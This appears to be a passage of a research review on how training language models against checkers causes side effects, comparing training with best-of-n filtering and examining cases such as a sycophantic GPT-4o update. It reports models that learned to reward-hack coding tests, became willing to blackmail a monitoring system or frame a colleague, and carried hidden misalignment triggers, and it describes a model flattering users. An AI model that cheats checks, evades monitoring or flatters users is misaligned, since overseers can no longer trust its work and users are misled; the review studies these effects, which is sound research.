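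Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found broader misalignment in a more artificial setting. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The system prompt hinted at both tricks. After training, they scored each model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from simulated conversations led by another model. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it would frame a human colleague to expand its role.

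Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. Models trained in a version with the loopholes closed were also less misaligned. But if the closed version kept the incorrect tests, no program could pass, and GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce, as in the runs where models never learned to cheat. Neither comparison would then show what happens to a model that earns the same rewards without cheating.

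Jose and Stastny tried two remedies based on presenting the cheating as acceptable. One was inoculation prompting, which adds an explanation to the prompt during training, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that hadn't. (Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in similar experiments.)

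The other remedy was to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. This worked by every measure of belief they used. The model described reward hacking favorably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating.

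Reinforcement learning then made the model trained on the documents more misaligned than the models that had never seen them. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more likely to interfere with the monitoring system. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny left out the measure of that interference.

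The same method could create a new association. When the documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, models that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override the existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have overridden it. Still, a model's stated opinion of a behavior poorly predicted how training on that behavior would change the model.

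### How common the effect is

Chen and colleagues provide the broadest count, with a benchmark covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each kind of failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option. In one, a student says they will judge advice on a research paper by how many references it includes, and the misaligned option is to add many references whether or not they are relevant. Chen and colleagues counted an increase in misaligned answers only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift from training the same model on harmless facts.

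In the test set, 95 of 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure (about 22%) showed such an increase. That share depends on which datasets the researchers included, so it isn't the risk of fine-tuning in general. Two of the nine test datasets consisted entirely of flawed answers, three mixed sycophantic answers into ordinary conversations, and four had no flaws added. Some of the increases were also small, and the count fell to 81 when Chen and colleagues required a rise of at least two percentage points.

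They also asked whether anyone could predict these increases from the training data. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random combination with an increase than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The best forecaster reached 0.80 by combining four pieces of information:

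- how consistently the dataset pushes toward the failure in question, as rated by a language model
- the highest such rating across all the failures, as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts
- how often that failure had appeared in earlier training runs
- how often the model chose the misaligned answer before training

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the same four pieces of information, so most of the improvement came from the information rather than the statistical model that combined it.

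A model's answers to multiple-choice questions don't necessarily show how it will behave when writing its own answers. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove risky examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. Models trained on the cleaned data were usually less misaligned on the multiple-choice questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the cleaned data and 0.13 with the full data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

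Domingues and colleagues scored mostly open-ended answers from eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each of eight behaviors, they computed

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the shares of misaligned answers before and after training. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from its starting rate to the worst possible one. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

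| Model | Δ, all behaviors | Δ, deception | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
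| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Size doesn't explain the differences. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may come from its design. Fine-tuning adjusted only some parts of each model, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers it didn't change the part that passes information between tokens. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost skills, since losing the ability to answer a question can look like dishonesty. Each combination had only one training run.

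A single misalignment rate can miss much of this. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original experiment, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A developer who runs only the eight questions could overlook a large change in a behavior such as deception.

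### Remedies that hide the behavior

Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, although the tests detected no misalignment at that level. In the coding data that Rajan audited, the reviewing models judged 6% to 11% of the examined patches to be wrong fixes. That is below both thresholds for misalignment but above the 5% at which the feature was already more active.

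Misalignment also seemed easy to reverse. Training on insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, but after Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated both remedies, mixing in good data and training on good data afterward. They then asked the usual test questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string inside a code template, a format that resembles the insecure-code training data.

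| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Training data with only 5% insecure code still caused some of it. The last row is the most encouraging, because later training removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the template, whereas mixing the same kinds of data together mostly hid it.

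A topic can also trigger misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Inoculation prompting also left triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers even under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Under that same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own. Reinforcement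 learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so it may leave weaker triggers, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test it. Their results are a reason to test inoculated models like Jose and Stastny's under variations of the training prompt before trusting inoculation.

Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2025 after using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that the models could cheat on. Dubiński and colleagues recount that further safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. Format and context also contribute to some unintended patterns in released models.

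Given these findings, tests of a model trained against a checker should include some prompts unlike the training data, to detect changes in behavior that spread broadly. Other prompts should keep the format and setting of the training prompts but ask about something else. For a model trained on coding tests, one such prompt could ask a question about money inside a code template.

Studies of remedies also need to control for ordinary properties of the training data, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then fine-tuned it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery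 largely disappeared, and more risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

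## Filtering at inference compared with training the property in

A developer who wants to avoid such side effects can leave the model's weights alone and filter its outputs, but this requires extra samples on every request. Training takes a lot of compute once and then less than filtering on each request, but it can change behavior on every prompt.

### What each approach costs

If a share p of outputs pass the check, sampling until one passes takes 1/p samples on average, which is 5 at a 20% pass rate and 50 at 2%. But a 95% chance of at least one pass requires 14 samples at a 20% pass rate and 149 at 2%. Filtering can't help on prompts where the model's outputs never pass.

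Training breaks even with filtering once the samples it avoids would have cost as much as the training run. Suppose a training run costs $5,000, each sample costs one cent, and training raises the pass rate from 2% to 50%. The average request then needs 2 samples instead of 50, so training breaks even after about 10,400 requests. If the pass rate had started at 20%, training would save only 3 samples per request, and breaking even would take about 167,000 requests.

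This calculation assumes that the requirement stays the same. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when people's preferences change, a developer who filters outputs has to update only the reward model, while one who trained the preferences in has to retrain the language model.

Filtering still affects the other properties of the outputs it returns. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact distribution for a pass/fail check. If the model fails with probability q, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each failing output by qⁿ⁻¹ and that of each passing output by (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q). In the earlier example, 20% of outputs pass with an average quality of 5, and the rest average 7. With 16 samples, 2.8% of the returned outputs still fail, and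 average quality falls from 6.6 to 5.06. Drawing more samples can't push the average below 5, but training can, because it can also make the worst passing outputs a larger share of those that pass.

### Win rate for a given amount of change

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n changes the output distribution, as measured by KL divergence, about as little as possible for the win rate it achieves. Win rate is the chance that a returned output scores higher than a fresh output from the original model.

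To see why, let u again be an output's rank from 0 to 1, so that the win rate is the average of u. At any given KL divergence, the distribution with the highest average u multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of u. Best-of-n multiplies that probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is an exponential of log u. For the high-ranking outputs that best-of-n mostly returns, log u is close to u − 1, so the two distributions are nearly the same.

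Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1), and equals that when outputs never tie. With 4 samples, the limit is 80% at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and the ideal distribution would reach about 80.4% at the same divergence. With 16 samples, both reach 94.1%. Reinforcement learning was much less efficient in the experiments with gold reward models.

The result concerns only the score that ranks the outputs. If that score favors long answers, best-of-n efficiently makes answers longer.

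### Imperfect scores and pessimistic sampling

Drawing more samples can backfire when the score is only an estimate of what people want. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √(n·ε²)

Here ε² is the score's average squared error on the original model's outputs. C, the coverage coefficient, is the average ratio of an output's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the original model, with outputs drawn from the comparison policy. If the comparison policy is the exact filter, C is 1/p, the average number of samples needed to get one that passes.

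The C/n part shrinks as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to include good outputs. The other part grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as probable, including rare ones whose scores are far too high. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so if the checker's typical error is a tenth as large, the best n is about 4.6 times as large. In practice nobody knows ε for a given prompt, so a developer can't easily tell when to stop adding samples.

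Huang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps working as n grows. They call it inference-time pessimism, because it puts limited trust in high scores:

1. Draw n outputs from the original model and score them.
2. Give each output a weight of max(0, (score − λ)/β). The developer picks β, and the program then finds the λ that makes the average weight 1.
3. Draw more outputs and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. An output with the highest possible score has a probability of 1.
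4. Return the first accepted output. After n rejections, return one more draw without checking it.

An output's weight rises linearly with its score, which limits how much any output can gain. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are mediocre and score 0.5, 19.9% are good and score 0.9, and 0.1% are worthless but mistakenly score 1.

| Method | Mediocre | Good | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
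| Best-of-20 | 1.2% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.05 | 0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With β = 0.05, λ is about 0.65, so mediocre outputs get a weight of 0, good ones about 5 and worthless ones about 7. It takes about seven draws on average to accept an output, and increasing n doesn't raise the share of worthless outputs. Best-of-20 does nearly as well here, but only if the developer knows to stop at 20.

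Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the shortfall is at most about √(C·ε²), a bound that no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Best-of-n guarantees only a bound of the cube root of C·ε². If C·ε² is 0.01, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.22.

The gains in their experiments were less clear. They tested Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, on three sets of mathematics and science questions with four reward models, allowing 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while pessimistic sampling raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n raised it by 13.1% and pessimistic sampling by 12.4%. Pessimistic sampling did better in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison used the best-performing β. These results cover only accuracy, not other properties of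 the answers.

The rule also protects only against checker error. A reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4" does contain five numbers, so its high score is correct, and distrusting high scores wouldn't remove it.

### When supervised training beats selection

If the developer has correct answers to learn from, supervised training may meet the requirement more reliably than filtering. Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare the two in a mathematical model where prompts and answers are strings of bits. Both methods get n training examples. Supervised training uses correct answers. Best-of-n uses the original model's own answers, marked right or wrong, to learn a checker, which then picks among new samples. The result depends on the model and the data:

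- **The model can represent the correct way of answering, and the training answers follow it exactly.** Supervised training does better on long answers. For answers of T tokens, its error shrinks like (log T)/n. The error of best-of-n can shrink as slowly as T·(log n)/n if only the last token counts, as it roughly does for an answer matcher. With T = 1,000, log T is only about 7.
- **The model can't represent the correct way of answering.** Supervised training can get every final answer wrong, however much data it has, even if another version of the model would get them all right. Best-of-n still gets some right, provided the original model sometimes does.
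- **The model can represent it, but the training answers deviate from it.** Both methods eventually succeed, but best-of-n can need far fewer examples.

Somerstep and colleagues give two reasons supervised training can fail. First, supervised training gives every token equal weight, so a model may fit the intermediate steps well but the one token that counts poorly. Second, the model learns to continue from a correct beginning, but in use it must continue from its own mistakes. They expect supervised training to do better as models become able to represent more.

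In this theory, the main drawback of best-of-n is having to learn a checker from examples. A developer who already has a program that checks the property avoids this. The theory covers only the checked property, so it can't show which method has fewer side effects.

### Code quality with equal numbers of samples

Kadam reviewed 628 studies and also ran new experiments, which measured side effects by scoring every program for correctness, maintainability, speed and security, regardless of which of these a technique was meant to improve.

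The main experiments compared ten techniques on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. Each technique got the same number of model calls per task. Best-of-n discarded programs that failed the public tests and ranked the rest by the number and severity of static analyzer warnings. On measures that this ranking didn't use, best-of-4 matched or beat five other ways of using the calls, such as planning first or having the model criticize its own code, in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons with each. With one call, asking for high-quality code increased the number of maintainability warnings on all four models.

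Kadam also trained the two Gemma models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on programs that passed the tests without warnings, DPO that preferred passing programs with fewer warnings, and GRPO that rewarded passing without warnings. The trained models also used best-of-4, so the table compares filtering alone with training plus filtering. The comparison excludes training time, which ranged from several hours to a few days per run.

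| Measure | Single output | Best-of-4 | Supervised + best-of-4 | DPO + best-of-4 | GRPO + best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | | | | | |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 12.9 |
| Judge's maintainability score (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| Programs both secure and working | 49.5% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
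| Correct on recent contests | 27.7% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | | | | | |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 28.9 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| Judge's maintainability score (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.44 |
| Programs both secure and working | 47.3% | 50.4% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 53.2% |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 89.2% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
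| Correct on recent contests | 23.0% | 24.1% | 24.0% | 22.9% | 22.8% |

Training clearly reduced the analyzer's issue counts below those of best-of-4, but the other measures of maintainability and security barely changed. Kadam concludes that training beat best-of-n only on the analyzer's counts. The exceptions were small. On Gemma 4 26B, the judge rated the supervised and GRPO models slightly higher and the DPO model slightly lower. The trained models also did better in a few comparisons of running time, but in none of processor instruction counts, which are a steadier measure of speed.

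The results for correctness are harder to interpret. On HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests, all three trained versions of Gemma 4 31B scored 8 to 11 points lower than a single output from the original. They showed no comparable loss on problems from programming contests held after the model's training data ended. The HumanEval+ problems may have been in Gemma's original training data, and the later training may have weakened its recall of the answers. The drop may also reflect the starting score of 96%, which left little room for improvement. On the contest problems, losses below about six points could have gone undetected.

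Filtering also lowered correctness. On both Gemma models, the HumanEval+ score of best-of-n fell as it drew more samples, and it was already two to three points lower with four samples than with one. The ranking used only the public tests and the analyzer's warnings, so an incorrect program with fewer warnings could rank above a correct one. Kadam therefore recommends comparing every technique with a single output as well as with best-of-n.

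A second set of experiments ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B and compared each with best-of-n on the main measure of the quality the technique targeted. One technique did better by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse by more than the margin, and the other 43 were within it. Chance alone would produce about two wins beyond the margin in 66 comparisons. Of the 29 techniques meant to improve security, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced more programs that were both secure and working.

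This comparison is somewhat unfair to training because best-of-n used about four calls per task, while most of the ten training techniques used one. Seven of the ten beat a single output on every measure they targeted, and three beat best-of-2. Training has achieved what the developer wanted if the model matches best-of-4 with one sample.

These tests show how training and filtering changed other properties of the code. Because they all used coding tasks, they can't show whether the trained models behaved differently in ordinary conversation.

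### New abilities or likelier answers

Filtering can only return answers that the model already produces, so training has a clear advantage if it creates new abilities. Researchers disagree about how often RLVR does this. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k samples.

Whether a model does better after training can depend on how many samples it gets per problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of 50 problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 8% to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen from about 80% to 50%.

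Tu and colleagues review the evidence on both sides. They cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that the gap between original and trained models often shrank when both got the same number of samples. In other work from that year, trained models' outputs became less varied, and a theoretical analysis suggested that RLVR usually removes more solutions than it adds to those a model can produce.

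Published scores can exaggerate the gains because they often average or combine different numbers of samples. Tu and colleagues reran released models under one protocol, and their results on the 2024 AIME problems differed from the published ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 points for Polaris-7B. Different prompts and dataset versions also contributed to such gaps.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from longer or modified training. ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer with a KL penalty and periodic resets, reportedly produced solutions that sampling from the original model did not. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had performed worst. In theorem proving, He and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already probable. When they added a bonus for unlikely correct answers and trained for longer, the model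 proved more theorems over many samples.

Some of the argument that RLVR teaches models new abilities relies on CoT-pass@k, a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if both the answer and the written reasoning are valid. Gains from RLVR often look larger on this measure, presumably because it excludes the original model's lucky guesses. But a language model usually has to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that part of the gap between pass@64 and CoT-pass@64 arose because some judgments ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict and were counted as rejections.

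*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training with a fixed limit on reasoning length greatly improved three small models when they had few tokens. When they had more tokens than the training limit, the gains were smaller and depended on the task. Some of the improvement under a tight limit may therefore come from the models using fewer tokens to do what they could already do.

Training doesn't have to reduce variety. Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, an older small model, to do well when a checker picks the best of several answers. One version of their method learns only from correct answers and weights each by

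N·qᴺ⁻¹·(1 − q)/(1 − qᴺ)

where q is the model's failure rate on the problem and N the number of samples. With 16 samples, a correct answer to a problem that the model fails 95% of the time gets a weight of 0.66. If the model fails half the time, the weight is only 0.0002, because 16 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer already. The model therefore has little reason to concentrate on its favorite solution to an easy problem. Across their methods, pass@32 on MATH rose from 60.0% to as much as 67.0%, while accuracy when a learned checker picked one of the 32 answers rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. They report no measures of properties other than accuracy.

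These findings are more compatible than the debate suggests. Standard RLVR seems mostly to raise the probability of answers the model could already give, while longer training and rewards that protect variety can add some new ones. If a developer plans to filter after training, the variety of the model's answers is worth measuring directly, because a filter has little to choose from when the model keeps giving the same answer.

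### Forgetting on unrelated tasks

Training can also erase abilities that filtering would leave intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this on prompts unrelated to the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they did dozens of supervised and GRPO runs with the same prompts but different settings. GRPO rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty. They tested the trained models on six other benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Filtering can't change behavior on these prompts, so the original model's scores also show how it would have done with filtering.

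As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on the other benchmarks stayed nearly the same. Supervised training reached a similar level of skill only with much larger drops in those scores, especially in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. They averaged this divergence over the original model's outputs, rather than over the trained model's as the usual KL penalty does. For the language models, a quadratic fit to this divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

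The fit was closer, at 96%, in a toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. A small image classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so there were many ways to be right. They measured how much the classifier forgot about recognizing clothes, which it had learned earlier. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting.

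The toy experiment also showed that supervised training isn't inherently worse than reinforcement learning. It forgot less when its labels came from the fully correct distribution closest to the classifier's original answers, and did equally well when they came from a classifier already trained by reinforcement learning.

To find out why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

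| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from the model being trained** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Answers from elsewhere** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two methods in the top row forgot less and had a lower KL divergence at the same accuracy. The source of the answers made the difference, and it also differed between GRPO and DPO in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments on constraints. Lai and colleagues, who also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less, had credited learning from wrong answers. The 1–0 Reinforce method amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, with fresh samples drawn throughout training. Training on filtered outputs can therefore preserve other abilities about as well as GRPO, as long as the outputs come from the current model.

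The theoretical explanation starts from the fact that exact filtering gives the distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the original model among those that always pass the check. Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training as repeatedly filtering the model's own outputs and fitting the model to the result. They prove that this process ends at the policy closest to the original that always passes. The proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, which is generally false for neural networks. As the stub example showed, a model that can't represent the filtered distribution may end up with a much worse one.

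Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Wei and colleagues' constraint training also used the models' own outputs, yet the models could solve fewer AIME problems afterward. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training and still change a model a lot.

Kadam's results weakly support the opposite conclusion. On Gemma 4 31B, the HumanEval+ score fell by 7.7 points with GRPO, 8.7 with supervised training and 10.6 with DPO, compared with a single output from the original model. On Gemma 4 26B, it rose by 3.7 points with GRPO and fell by 0.5 with supervised training. These gaps between methods are small, and the tasks resemble the training task, so the results provide little evidence about forgetting on other kinds of tasks.

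*RL's Razor* is also limited in what it can show about unchecked behavior because most of its benchmarks test knowledge and problem solving. After constraint training, Tülu 3 kept most of its scores on tests like these while its open-ended chat answers got much worse. A model could pass the *RL's Razor* test of forgetting even if it had become curt, overconfident or less willing to admit ignorance.

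### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Some methods train a model so that a single output follows the same distribution as the best of n outputs from the original model. They aim to change behavior as little as best-of-n does while generating only one sample. Two examples are *BOND* (2025), by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues.

BoNBoN trains on the best and worst of n outputs to each prompt. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the original model's outputs that score below it, so Gui and colleagues can calculate how far training should separate the two. With four samples, the log-probability of the best output should rise by an average of 5.5 nats relative to that of the worst. Training therefore aims for a specific distribution, whereas a reward only for passing the check favors no particular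 mix of passing outputs.

Gui and colleagues report that the trained model often won against the original, while other aspects of its outputs changed very little. This fits the results on forgetting, since for a pass/fail check the distribution the model is trained to imitate is close to the one exact filtering would produce.

However, imitation doesn't remove the filter's effects. If filtering makes stubs more common among the returned replies, a model that imitates those replies perfectly will write stubs just as often. After training, the model may also write stubs on prompts where nobody asked for exactly five numbers, and the developer can no longer undo the habit by switching the filter off.

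## Observations of deployed models

Controlled experiments usually change one reward and test the model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. Companies that run chatbots train on many rewards at once, and their users then ask about all kinds of things. At that scale, even rare habits become visible. A habit that appears in one reply out of 10,000 has a 3% chance of appearing at least once on IFBench's 300 prompts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same habit would have appeared at least 50,000 times a week. But so much changes between releases that it's hard to tell what caused a habit.

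### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of a reward for one property changing another. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI counted some of its verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common. OpenAI then made four measurements:

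1. **Where the words appeared.** "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.
2. **What the rewards favored.** OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.
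3. **Whether the habit spread.** As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt.
4. **Whether the words got into later training data.** The supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 had many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most of the frogs were legitimate.

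To explain these measurements, OpenAI inferred that the reward made creature words more common under the Nerdy prompt and that the habit transferred to other prompts. In this account, some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised training, which made the model even more likely to use the words.

There is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit. Comparing outputs for the same task is close to measuring the covariance between the reward and creature words within each prompt, and a positive covariance predicts that the model will mention goblins more often. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the score differences, so we can't tell how large an increase to expect.

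The evidence for transfer is weaker. Creature mentions would rise in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt if training on Nerdy prompts made creature words more likely everywhere, but also if some other part of the training encouraged them in both cases. OpenAI would need to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward to separate these explanations, and it reports no such run.

The feedback loop is the least certain part. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the creature examples in GPT-5.5's data came from rewarded outputs, or how the model would have behaved without them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have been trained with the same reward as well as on the reused examples.

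OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. That drop is weak evidence about training because it came from removing the prompt, not from changing the weights. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to its Codex prompt.

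### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o had caused a more serious problem. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

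Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 15% of the total reward, flattery changes the total by 0.85 × (−0.2) + 0.15 × 0.5, or about −0.10, so training discourages it. Now suppose a second change shifts another 15% of the weight from the primary reward to something that favors agreeable answers just as much. Flattery then changes the total by 0.70 × (−0.2) + 0.30 × 0.5, or +0.01, so training starts to encourage it.

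Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly used the same signal as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it will score higher on both the test and the reward.

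OpenAI describes its explanation of the sycophancy as an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

### Hallucination in reasoning models

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, with a system card that compares them with the older o1 (OpenAI, 2025). Both new models gave false answers much more often than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The card also covers SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions.

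| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PersonQA** | | | |
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Hallucinated, out of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| **SimpleQA** | | | |
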